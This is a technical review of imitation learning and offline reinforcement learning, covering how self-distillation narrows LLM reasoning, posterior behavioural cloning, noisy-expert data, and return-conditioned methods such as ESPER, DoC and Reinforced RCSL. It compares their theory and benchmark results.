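A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to search for it, and a student trained to imitate it may stop searching too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". On 100 mathematics problems, the model used them about 183 times per response without the solution and nine times with the full solution.

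They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either without help or with the solution in view. Training on the unaided responses changed its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the responses written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Those responses taught the model to write as if it already knew the answer, which is another form of relying on information it will lack when it acts.

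The responses written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the loss of uncertainty words may not be the only cause. To test the effect of that loss separately, Kim and colleagues penalised uncertainty words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell again, but by less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that AIME accuracy fell in all five models after training on correct responses with suppressed uncertainty, from 80% to 43% in the largest model.

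Self-distillation did not always lower performance in this way. Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, models trained with self-distillation learned quickly and gave much shorter answers. With 512, they fell behind models trained with GRPO even on the training problems. Their performance on unfamiliar problems suffered most when there were few training problems. The experiment varied the range of problems, which resembles state coverage, but not the variety of solutions to each problem, so it provides little evidence about action diversity.

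A teacher that changed along with the student made the loss worse. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then made the student even more confident. Keeping the teacher fixed gave better results.

### Answer diversity

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) comes closest to testing the 2021 warning in language models. The teacher receives one correct answer to the question, either from another of the student's attempts or from a different model, and then scores a new attempt. The paper shows mathematically that this scoring can favour a common correct answer over a rare one even when both deserve the same reward.

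In their analysis, the student minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on how much an example changes the teacher's probability for that answer, averaged over examples on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model uses method A for 80% of its correct answers and method B for 20%, and an example of either method multiplies the teacher's odds for that method by four. If the examples follow the same 80/20 split, the student's share of A rises to 90%. Adding an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the student's original policy reduces this to 86%. With such a penalty, the optimal policy under ordinary reinforcement learning would keep the 80/20 split, because both methods receive the same reward.

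Tests on science questions showed a related pattern. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer and the share of questions with at least one correct answer out of 16.

| Model and training | One answer | Any of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

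Self-distillation gave better single answers, but extra attempts solved fewer new questions. This is weak evidence that the model lost strategies, because the questions were multiple choice. With four options, random guessing would include the correct answer in 99% of sets of 16 attempts. A model whose answers vary can therefore score well in the last column without having several ways to solve a problem.

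A second experiment measured strategies directly. Models had to find a path through a graph with several routes to the target, some shorter than others, each passing through a different category of items, such as birds or fruits. Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted the categories in 64 answers to the same problem, and the self-distilled model used the fewest. It also solved none of the harder graphs where some of the usual routes were blocked, while models trained with GRPO solved some.

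They then gave the teacher correct examples from other models, using several increasingly diverse datasets. The student's answers remained narrow with every dataset. This direct test of demonstration diversity only partly supports the warning. A teacher with a known correct answer was associated with narrower behaviour, as the warning would suggest, but more varied demonstrations should have helped if narrow ones were the main cause. The teacher's own bias towards familiar routes, or repeated training that strengthens small differences, could explain why they did not.

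The study compared self-distillation with GRPO, not with an otherwise identical teacher that had no example, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the example. The results also depend on the measure of diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy over the next piece of text than the GRPO models, even though their extra attempts solved fewer new questions. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same strategy, so measuring entropy at each step would have missed the loss of diversity found in the graph experiment.

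## Trials of methods that widen the range of actions

When Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a language model's teacher more varied examples, the student's answers stayed narrow. Robotics researchers have had better results from adding variety, either by collecting noisier demonstrations or by training a clone to try actions that are rare or missing in the log. But the gains depend on the learner, and some kinds of variety lower performance.

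### Noisy-expert data

Kumar and colleagues compare cloning with offline reinforcement learning on tasks where a trajectory's return is at most 1, such as tasks that a robot either completes or fails. If an optimal expert produced the data and the learner starts from the same places, no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning can do better if the starting places change or if only a few states are *critical*, meaning states where few actions are good enough. For example, a robot can take many paths through a wide tunnel but has to steer precisely at a narrow doorway. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most actions in the tunnel are acceptable, while cloning trains the robot to copy the expert's exact path as if it were the only correct one.

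The difference grows when the demonstrator is imperfect. The error bound for cloning contains the term (C − 1)H/2, which more data do not reduce. Here H is the length of the task and C is the coverage number from the single-policy guarantee, calculated for the best policy. The bound for pessimistic offline reinforcement learning is on the order of √(CSH/N), where S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps, so it shrinks as N grows.

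This led Kumar and colleagues to ask whether noisy data could be better than expert data. They assume that any state–action pair that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's behaviour also makes up at least b of the data. Under this assumption, the error bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, while the bound for cloning an expert grows with H. Since no return exceeds 1, a bound of order √H is useful for comparing growth rates but not as a practical guarantee.

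The test of this idea used a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. The expert data contained only the successful attempts of a scripted program. The noisy data came from the same program with noise added, and included its failures too. With the noise, the program opened and closed drawers successfully 40% to 50% of the time. Each dataset had 5,000 trajectories.

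| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an obstacle first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns use the same algorithm, so most of the improvement over cloning came from the data. But the noisy data had more unusual states than the expert data as well as more varied actions, and they included failures that a learner could compare with successes. Every expert recording ended in success, so its rewards gave little information about which actions to avoid. The trial therefore supports collecting noisy data for a learner that uses rewards, but it does not isolate the effect of action diversity.

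In tests on seven Atari games, half of the noisy data came from the end of a program's training and half from its earliest stages. CQL trained on this mixture scored higher on five games than a policy cloned from pure expert data. It scored higher than CQL trained on pure expert data on four games and lower on three.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler method that estimates the value of the demonstrator's behaviour and improves on that behaviour once. With the mixed data, this method scored below the policy cloned from pure expert data on all seven games. It rates an action by what happened when the demonstrator kept playing, much as return conditioning does, and the early-stage program often played badly afterwards. Noisy data may therefore help a return-conditioned policy less than they help CQL.

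### Adding a clone's own attempts

When no noisy expert is available, Kumar and colleagues recommend cloning the demonstrations, saving the clone's attempts during testing, and running offline reinforcement learning on the demonstrations and attempts together. Engineers usually run these tests anyway, so the method takes little extra work beyond labelling each attempt as a success or failure. However, Kumar and colleagues' own trials used the noisy program and the early Atari data instead. The method is also limited because a clone that never takes an action cannot supply examples of it.

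Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, ran a similar test on two simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a value network on the demonstrations plus all of a clone's attempts, including failures. They then sampled eight action sequences in each new state and estimated the true value of each sequence from 16 simulated continuations. The network picked the better of two sequences 52% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These estimates are rough, which would lower the measured accuracy, but the network still seems to have learned little from the added attempts about which action was better in a given state.

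### Counting unseen actions

Posterior behavioural cloning, the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues, is designed to restore actions that a clone loses because a small log happens to omit them. It treats the log as incomplete evidence about the demonstrator. Before looking at the log, the method counts every way of dividing probability among the A available actions as equally likely. It then averages over all these possible demonstrators, giving more weight to those that explain the log better. The resulting *posterior* policy gives each action the probability

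(T(s,a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

This is the same as adding one imaginary example of each action to the log. The table shows the result for a state with 20 visits and four actions.

| Action | Times recorded | Clone | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 85% | 18/24, or 75% |
| Second | 2 | 10% | 3/24, or 12.5% |
| Third | 1 | 5% | 2/24, or 8.3% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0% | 1/24, or 4.2% |

If the fourth action were still missing after 2,000 visits, its probability would fall to 1/2,004, or 0.05%. The method therefore adds less variety as the number of logged visits grows, and its behavior approaches that of an ordinary clone.

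Taking the common action 75% of the time instead of 85% could hurt performance, so the final policy gives most of its weight to the clone. The posterior policy gets a weight of 1/max{A, H, log(HT)}, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and T the number of demonstrations. With four actions, ten steps and 20 demonstrations, this weight is one tenth. The first action then has a probability of 84% and the fourth 0.42%, ignoring a small adjustment in the proof. If the demonstrator takes the fourth action 5% of the time, the policy needs about 12 times as many attempts as the demonstrator before taking it.

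Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's average shortfall from the demonstrator has the same upper bound as the clone's, up to a constant. With high probability, the mixture also covers every action the demonstrator takes rarely, with γ at about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors. For more common actions, the guarantee can be weaker by a further factor of up to A. They also prove that no method with the clone's performance guarantee can raise γ much above 1/A in every task. These results concern only whether the policy tries the demonstrator's actions, not how much practice it would need to find the best one.

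### The cost of uniform noise

A simpler remedy is to have the clone choose an action at random on a fixed fraction of steps. To give the fourth action a probability of 1/24, the clone would need to choose at random on one step in six. But it would do this in every state, including those where thousands of recordings show the same action and a mistake ends the task.

Proposition 3 of the same paper shows that, in some tasks, a policy with uniform noise can stay within ε of the demonstrator's return only if it acts at random at most 32ε of the time, which limits γ to at most 64ε/A. In a two-action task with ε = 0.001, γ is at most 0.032, so the policy may need more than 30 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try an action. With ε = 0.0001, it may need more than 300 times as many.

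This trade-off gets worse with more demonstrations. The cloned policy improves, so the noisy policy can match it only with less noise, which reduces coverage. The coverage guarantee for posterior cloning changes only by logarithmic factors as the number of demonstrations grows.

### An ensemble for continuous actions

A robot arm's movements are continuous, so a program cannot count how often each one occurred. The practical version estimates the uncertainty from disagreement among many networks:

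1. Create many versions of the dataset by drawing demonstration data at random with replacement, so that each version repeats some examples and omits others.
2. Train a simple network on each version to predict the demonstrator's action from the state.
3. In each state, measure how much the networks' predictions vary.
4. Train the final policy on the original data, but add random noise to each recorded action, with more noise where the predictions vary more.

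The final policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent a wide range of actions. Training needs no rewards or practice. In tests on one task, about 100 networks worked best, and too much noise lowered the score before and after practice.

The method is exact in a simple case where the demonstrator's actions have variance 1 around an unknown average with a standard normal prior. The added noise then has a variance of 1/(1 + n) after n recorded actions, which is 0.5 after one action and 0.048 after 20.

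But when the demonstrations are very narrow, the ensemble can miss alternatives that the counting rule would include. Suppose a driver always passes an obstacle on the left. Every version of the dataset then contains only left turns, so the networks will probably all predict a left turn. The added noise would produce slightly different left turns, but no examples of passing on the right.

### Results on simulated and real arms

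Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on three Robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg) and 16 kitchen tasks from Libero. Both are simulated benchmarks with human demonstrations. One comparison method, fixed noise, added the same amount of noise to the recorded actions in every state.

They improved each policy with *best-of-N selection*. They first ran the policy for 1,000 attempts and trained a value network on the successes and failures. In the final test, the policy generated several actions at each step, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value.

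| Task | Clone, before practice | Posterior cloning, before practice | Clone, with selection | Fixed noise, with selection | Posterior cloning, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |

Posterior cloning scored highest in three of the four rows, and fixed noise did slightly better on Can. With 2,000 attempts, posterior cloning also led on Can, at 84.5% against 82.4%. On Libero, fixed noise, a crude way of adding variety, still achieved nearly half of posterior cloning's improvement over ordinary cloning.

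On Lift, selection lowered the clone's score from 71.0% to 59.4%, and even with 2,000 attempts the clone reached only 68.1%. Posterior cloning's own score rose by less than five points, so most of its 15-point advantage came from avoiding that loss.

Another test on Lift separately varied which policy collected the 2,000 attempts and which proposed actions in the final test. When posterior cloning proposed the actions, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time with attempts collected by the clone and 81.3% with attempts collected by posterior cloning. When the clone proposed them, it succeeded 68.1% of the time with the clone's attempts and 29.4% with posterior cloning's. The benefit therefore came from the wider choice of actions in the final test, not from better exploration.

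The method also helped two algorithms that improve a policy through continued practice. One reached 75% success on Lift and Can with about half as many attempts as when it started from a clone, and the other did the same on Square.

The researchers trained both kinds of policy on a real robot arm, using ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts and selection, posterior cloning succeeded in 13 of 20 tests and ordinary cloning in 5. On the related task of picking up a banana, posterior cloning succeeded in 16 of 20 tests and ordinary cloning in 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

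### Coverage lost during training

Wagenmaker and colleagues found almost no loss of performance before practice, but Sun and colleagues found a loss on some tasks. They measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@k with a large k shows whether the policy can succeed at all from each position.

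Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 20% from another. Its average success rate is 35%, and its pass@10 is about 95%. If further training changes the two rates to 80% and 0%, the average rises to 40% but pass@10 falls to 50%. When Sun and colleagues trained clones on 200 demonstrations per task, pass@10 peaked earlier than the ordinary success rate and then often declined.

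Overfitting seems to be the cause. Late in training, the clones' actions matched the recorded actions more closely than new actions from the same expert did. Long training alone can thus make a clone narrower than its demonstrator. Any test of whether future information narrows a policy needs to account for this, for example by comparing policies at several stages of training.

Across five simulated tasks, posterior cloning had a higher pass@10 than ordinary cloning, but a lower pass@1 on some tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the noisy action may no longer suit the unchanged camera image. Their alternative, JointAug, trains a generative model to produce matching pairs of observations and actions, then trains the policy on equal amounts of real and generated data. It had a higher pass@10 than posterior cloning, and its pass@1 matched or exceeded that of ordinary cloning.

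Stopping training earlier is an option that takes fewer resources. Sun and colleagues sampled many actions from each saved version of a policy and compared them with an expert's actions in held-out recordings. They used the smallest errors to measure coverage and the largest to measure reliability, then chose the version with the best balance. On a real arm that pushed a T-shaped block, the chosen version, from epoch 46 of 200, beat the final version by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 points on pass@5, although the test used only 20 starting positions.

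### Variety during data collection

Researchers can also add noise while the expert is acting. Typically, the program disturbs the expert's movement but records the action the expert intended, so the data include examples of recovering from unfamiliar positions. This widens the range of states in the data, but not necessarily the range of actions.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tried widening the range of actions by adding noise, using a scripted expert whose actions depended on more than the current state. Success improved at some settings, but the noise did not clearly reduce the robot's need to commit to long sequences of actions. The paper does not treat this as a clean test, because the noise can hide what the expert was trying to do and may make several actions seem possible in the same situation.

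*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) replaced between 1% and 50% of the demonstrator's actions in the Atari game BeamRider with random ones. The learner, which also practised in the game, scored 11,453 with clean demonstrations, 8,893 with 5% random actions and 10,735 with 50%. Scores did not rise or fall steadily as the share of random actions increased, and the test covered only one game.

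Variety in tasks and scenes has clearer benefits. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* compared three ways to select a tenth of a large robot dataset for pretraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, policies averaged 0.33 with recordings from a limited set of scenes, 0.36 with the tasks most relevant to the test, and 0.46 with recordings from every task, even though this last selection contained fewer examples of the skills in the test.

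Differences in the demonstrators' speed, by contrast, lowered performance. The researchers trained a network to predict the usual speed in each situation, then stretched or shortened the recorded movements to match that speed. This raised the average from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times the pretraining data. The method is unsuitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

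He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Data Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generated varied data before knowing the task. They trained a group of policies to behave as differently from one another as possible and stored each policy's data separately. Once they had a reward for the task, they scored all the datasets and trained only on the one with the highest average return. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in six different directions this way. The variety lay mainly between the datasets, so the final policy was trained on little of it. According to their theory, a broader dataset can also sometimes impair learning.

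### Future-conditioned learners

The trials of noisy-expert data, posterior cloning and JointAug did not include a future-conditioned learner. The experiment by Luo and colleagues with a real robot arm comes closest. More varied paths lowered success on two of its three tasks. Their policy, ACT, learns with a latent summary of the demonstrator's upcoming actions and replaces it with a fixed value at test time. They did not train a version without the summary, so the result does not show whether future information made the policy more or less sensitive to variety.

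In theory, adding noise to the actions the demonstrator carries out should help a return-conditioned policy. In the earlier example, the rare action succeeds 90% of the time and the common one 60%. If noise raises the rare action's share of the data from 5% to 20%, its share after conditioning on success rises from 7.3% to 27%. But noise at later steps causes more failures. If the share of trajectories that achieve the requested return falls from 100% to 40%, the error bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues rises from 3 to 4.5 for a ten-step task with ε = 0.01.

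Posterior cloning could cause a different problem, because it changes the recorded action but keeps the rest of the trajectory, which followed the original action. A slightly different steering angle might matter little, but if the noise changed "go" to "wait" at the junction, the log would pair waiting with a crossing that succeeded because the driver went. A future-conditioned learner would then learn the wrong outcome for waiting. To avoid this, engineers could let the noisier policy act in a simulator and record what happens.

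## Trials of methods that correct what is learned from outcomes

Engineers can also leave the log unchanged and correct what the learner concludes from the recorded outcomes. Researchers have proposed a different correction for each of three problems. A high return may be due to luck. The learner may keep too much of the *data's prior*, the demonstrator's odds of choosing one action over another, which the Bayes formula starts from. The best course of action may be split across several recordings.

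### Lucky returns

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between three actions that appear equally often in the log. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other averages −5. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and the −2.5 gamble one-third of the time, so its average reward is −0.17. More data would not help, because the policy already matches the recorded choices that received a reward of 1.

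A narrow log can make this much worse. If the demonstrator had taken the −2.5 gamble 95% of the time and the safe action the other 5%, the same request would make the policy gamble 90% of the time and average about −2.2.

The remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each recording with the average return of similar behaviour:

1. A network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. Training favours clusters that help to predict the recorded actions, and penalises clusters that help another network to predict the next state.
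2. A further network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this average. At test time, the user requests a high average return.

Wins and losses from the same gamble go into the same cluster, because separate clusters would reveal how the bet turned out. Only the safe action's cluster averages 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always takes the safe action, even if that action makes up only 5% of the log. In this example, correcting for luck also removes the data's prior over actions.

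This works only if the rare action gets its own cluster, which is less certain with narrow data. Putting two actions in separate clusters improves the prediction of actions by at most H(A|S), which is 0.29 bits for a 95/5 split and 0.08 bits for 99/1. This gain is so small that training might leave both actions in one cluster. Paster and colleagues collected the gambling data with a random policy, so their test would not have revealed this problem.

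#### Results on games

The table shows each method's best average return. The highest possible value is 1 in every task, and each result comes from three training runs.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.20 in the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column when it should. Half the data came from a near-optimal player and half from one that always played in that column, a strategy that relies on the opponent not blocking it. The paper gives two scores for Decision Transformer, and the lower one is more plausible because a return-conditioned policy with a simpler network scored 0.24.

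One test used a version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, that ended with a reward of 1 when the player made a 128 tile. A trained program and a random player supplied 5 million steps of data. Decision Transformer did no better with all of this data than with 5% of it.

Luck may not fully explain the 2048 result. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* attributes failures from lucky returns to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. In 2048 the two are the same, since the only returns are 0 and 1. Decision Transformer may have done badly because it kept too much of the behavior in its training data, including the random player's moves in games it happened to win.

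ESPER's clusters had average returns close to those of the two players that supplied the data, so requesting a high average seems to have selected the better player's behaviour. This is useful when a log mixes demonstrators of different skill, but ESPER would have little to select from if all the data came from one consistent expert.

#### Limits and costs

In a deterministic environment, ESPER can put every trajectory in its own cluster and label it with its own return, which makes the method ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL datasets, its scores were mostly close to Decision Transformer's, with some larger differences in both directions.

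Each ESPER training run took about an hour on one graphics processor. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment. Paster and colleagues also warn that the adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings and that the clusters can vary between runs.

They also prove that a policy trained on unlimited data can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the request reveals nothing about chance events beyond what the history already shows. Yang and colleagues found an error in an earlier version of the proof. Suppose a cluster contains two recordings, one with two left turns and one with two right turns. A policy without memory chooses each turn at random, so half the time it turns once in each direction, which neither recording shows. The corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers its earlier actions, although policies without memory worked well in practice.

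### Removing what the agent cannot control

Dichotomy of Control (DoC), the method of Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to an inferred latent. PGIF's information bottleneck limits all information about the future, whereas DoC tries to remove only the information about chance events:

1. An encoder summarises the next part of a recording in a latent, z, and the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history and z.
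2. Another network tries to distinguish the reward and next state that really followed from randomly drawn ones. Training changes z until it no longer helps with this task. The latent can still show what the demonstrator chose to do.
3. A value network estimates the average return for each z, and a prior network learns which latents occur from the starting state.
4. At test time, the program draws many latents from the prior and gives the policy the one with the highest estimated return.

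One of their tests uses the example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which ordinary return conditioning takes the better of two actions only half the time. The better action makes up a share p of the log and fails with probability p. With 1,000 samples, DoC came close to the best possible average return for every p from 0.1 to 0.5. At p = 0.1, it came close to the best possible average of 0.9 even though the better action made up only a tenth of the log.

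A version that replaced DoC's constraint with a KL penalty did about as well when p was small, so the constraint does not explain all of the gain. Choosing the latent by its value also matters, because the policy can then act on a rare latent every time, rather than only as often as it occurs in the data.

The program still has to draw that latent. If latents for the better action make up 5% of the prior, there is a 36% chance that 20 draws include none of them, and it takes 59 draws to bring that chance below 5%. Choosing the highest estimate also favours overestimates. A latent based on two lucky recordings can look better than one based on hundreds of ordinary recordings, and DoC has no pessimism penalty to correct for this. The test had about 100 examples of the better action even at p = 0.1, so it would not have shown this problem with small samples.

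On FrozenLake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways, Yang and colleagues made demonstrations by mixing random actions into a trained program's behaviour. With 30% random actions, DoC, Decision Transformer and the KL version performed similarly. With 70%, DoC still did reasonably well, while the other two had little advantage over cloning. DoC's advantage grew as random actions made the demonstrations worse, but this is a different problem from expert data with too little variety.

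In robot simulations with added noise, both latent methods generally beat Decision Transformer, and DoC helped more on the harder tasks. The researchers tried three penalty weights for the KL version and reported the best result, but used only one weight for DoC, so the comparison did not favour their own method.

#### Hidden knowledge

DoC's guarantee assumes that actions have the same results in the log as in the environment, but a hidden confounder can make this false. In the windy corridor, the demonstrator waited whenever the wind was dangerous, so the log contains no failures beside the lava. Going forward there always succeeds in the log, so neither ESPER nor DoC can detect the role of luck and correct for it. CauCRL's pessimistic model was designed for this problem, while Robust Type Conditioning deals with leakage of outside events.

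### Dividing out the data's prior

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that have a policy for each of several goals and train on relabelled data from all of these policies. Conditioning on a goal improves on the average of the policies, but the result can be worse than the policy the learner already had for that goal. In one of the paper's examples, a single round of training lowered the return by 13%. This happens because training averages across commands, a problem that also occurs in upside-down reinforcement learning.

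Their remedy, *normalised* outcome-conditioned cloning, removes the average from the result:

1. Train a policy π(a|s,o) to predict the recorded action from the state and the outcome.
2. Train an ordinary clone, π_N(a|s), on the same data without the outcome.
3. Draw several candidate actions from the current policy for the requested goal.
4. Score each candidate by π(a|s,o)/π_N(a|s), and choose among them with probabilities proportional to the scores.

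The earlier 95/5 example shows what the division does. The rare action succeeds 90% of the time and the common one 60%.

| | Rare action | Common action |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5% | 95% |
| Policy conditioned on success | 7.3% | 92.7% |
| Second row divided by first | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Final choice, with equal numbers of candidates | 60% | 40% |

The scores have the same 3-to-2 ratio as the success rates, so they no longer reflect the demonstrator's preference. A program that always picked the higher score would take the rare action every time. However, if the candidates are drawn from the clone, only 5% of them are the rare action, and that action's final share is again 7.3%.

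#### Errors with rare actions

Suppose a rare action has a true success rate of 30%, compared with 60% for the usual action, and appears once in 100 visits. That one attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it does, and 59 of the 99 common choices also succeed, ordinary conditioning raises the rare action's share from 1% to 1.7%. After division, with equal numbers of candidates, its share is 63%, so a single lucky attempt leads the policy to choose the worse action most of the time.

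Network errors can have the same effect. If an action's true probability is 0.1% with or without the outcome, its score should be 1. But if the conditioned policy outputs 0.2% and the clone outputs 0.05%, the score is 4, even though errors this small hardly affect the training loss.

Pessimistic methods lower the score of an action with few examples. Normalisation scores the action by its recorded success rate, however few examples there are, so it doesn't penalise good actions for being rare, but it also promotes some bad ones.

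#### The guarantee and the tests

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that repeated normalised training approaches an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the learner fits every probability exactly and reuses a recording for another goal only when the two goals' policies would have produced it with nearly equal probability. If the ratio of those probabilities is within ε of 1, the policy's eventual return falls short of the optimum by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 1, this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00005. The main experiments did not apply the restriction on reuse, and the proof ignores sampling error, which makes rare actions risky.

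Tests of the method covered five goal-reaching tasks, with five training runs each. On the original tasks, the median improvement over ordinary outcome-conditioned cloning was 3%. It rose to 62% when the goals came from a restricted range, and to 149% with a log in which the program took its best action only 5% of the time.

The 149% improvement is good evidence that the data's prior can limit a learner when the best action is rare. But that log was not narrow, because the program chose at random among all the other actions 95% of the time. With ten possible actions, for example, H(A|S) would be about 3.3 bits, almost the maximum. In expert data, one good action is common and the alternatives have few examples, so normalisation would help less and be more likely to promote a bad action.

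### Combining parts of different recordings

A policy corrected for luck and the data's prior may still miss a good route if no single recording follows it from start to finish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DoC does not combine recordings.

In the earlier example of two sets of recordings that meet at a junction, suppose drivers leaving town A take the junction road on 20% of trips and always choose the wrong exit, while drivers from town B choose the right exit and earn a reward of 1.

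Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that varied data do not always solve this problem. They construct pairs of tasks with different rewards whose logs contain the same combinations of state, action and return-to-go. A return-conditioned policy that uses only the current state therefore learns the same behavior from both logs, and its return falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible in one of the tasks. This happens even though the tasks are deterministic and each log contains every action in every state.

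Value-based methods can combine recordings through bootstrapping, but the network must be able to represent every intermediate estimate as well as the final values. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe a family of tasks in which the network required for this grows in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy needs only a small network of fixed size. They therefore look for another way to combine recordings.

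#### Imagined recordings

Their method, model-based return-conditioned supervised learning (MBRCSL), works as follows:

1. Train a model of the environment on the log.
2. Train a clone of the demonstrator.
3. Let the clone act inside the model to generate imagined trajectories.
4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the enlarged dataset.

In the junction example, the clone leaves A by the junction road on 20% of imagined trips. If the log shows the right exit on half of all visits to the junction, 10% of the imagined trips earn the reward, and the return-conditioned policy now has complete examples of the route. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report that the method outperformed model-free and model-based alternatives on several simulated robotics problems.

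The clone still has the demonstrator's habits, so when the data are narrow it rarely combines the choices that make up a useful route. A route that needs two choices, each with a 5% probability, appears in one imagined trip in 400, and a route that needs four appears in one in 160,000. The program can generate more trips without new data, but errors in the model affect all of them, and a high return can be due to luck in an imagined trip as well as in a real one.

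#### The best return from each state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change the target while the policy is running. Their method is called Reinforced RCSL:

1. Train an ordinary return-conditioned policy.
2. Train another network to estimate the highest return-to-go recorded from each state.
3. At every step, give the policy this estimate as its target, instead of the original target minus the rewards received so far.

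At the junction, the highest recorded return is 1, so the policy takes the right exit. At A, however, every recorded trip has a return of 0, so the target does not favor either road. The policy takes the junction road 20% of the time, as the demonstrator did, and earns the reward on only 20% of trips.

An extended version fixes this by relabelling the data. It replaces each recorded return-to-go with the step's reward plus the best return recorded from the next state, whenever that sum is higher. After one pass, trips from A through the junction have a return of 1, so the policy takes that road every time. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task with H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. The procedure closely resembles dynamic programming. Their benchmark experiments used the version without relabelling.

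#### Rare successes and luck

The network in step 2 estimates the best return from a state using quantile regression at a chosen level. At a level of 0.95, for example, 95% of the recorded returns from that state should be no higher than the estimate. The theory requires a level above 1 − c/2, where c is the share of recordings from the state that achieve the best return. A similar technique, expectile regression, gave comparable benchmark results.

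The required level therefore depends on how rare success is. In a simulated maze, Liu and colleagues varied the share of recordings that led to the goal. When 10% of recordings did, a level of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, the level had to rise to 0.99, and 0.90 failed.

A high level helps the learner detect rare successes, but in a noisy task some of these are only luck. In the earlier example, the safe choice returns 0.99 and the gamble returns 1 only 1% of the time. The best recorded return is 1, so a program that found this value exactly would always gamble. Liu and colleagues state that their method can fail in random environments. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that in games, a high return may also be due to a weak opponent. An earlier remedy uses worst-case returns, but its estimates are accurate only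 if the result of each move is certain.

#### Benchmark results

On nine D4RL walking and running datasets, RvS averaged between 54.5 and 58.2, depending on which of three fixed targets it used, while Reinforced RCSL averaged 66.9. Most of this gain may have come from choosing a suitable target for each dataset, because the best of the three RvS results on each dataset average 65.2. Finding those targets would require trial runs, which Reinforced RCSL avoids. With Decision Transformer as the policy, the improvement was small, from 74.7 to 76.4.

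AntMaze is a better test of combining recordings. The table shows scores with quantile regression. The hybrid also uses learned values, as does QT, an earlier transformer-based method.

| Maze | Decision Transformer | With Reinforced RCSL | Hybrid with learned values | QT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 59.2 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| umaze-diverse | 53.0 | 62.4 | 88.2 | 96.7 |
| medium-diverse | 0 | 3.4 | 48.4 | 59.3 |

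In the medium maze, Reinforced RCSL almost never reached the goal on its own, but adding learned values raised its score to 48.4. The method therefore still needed value estimates in practice, even though it can in theory combine recordings.

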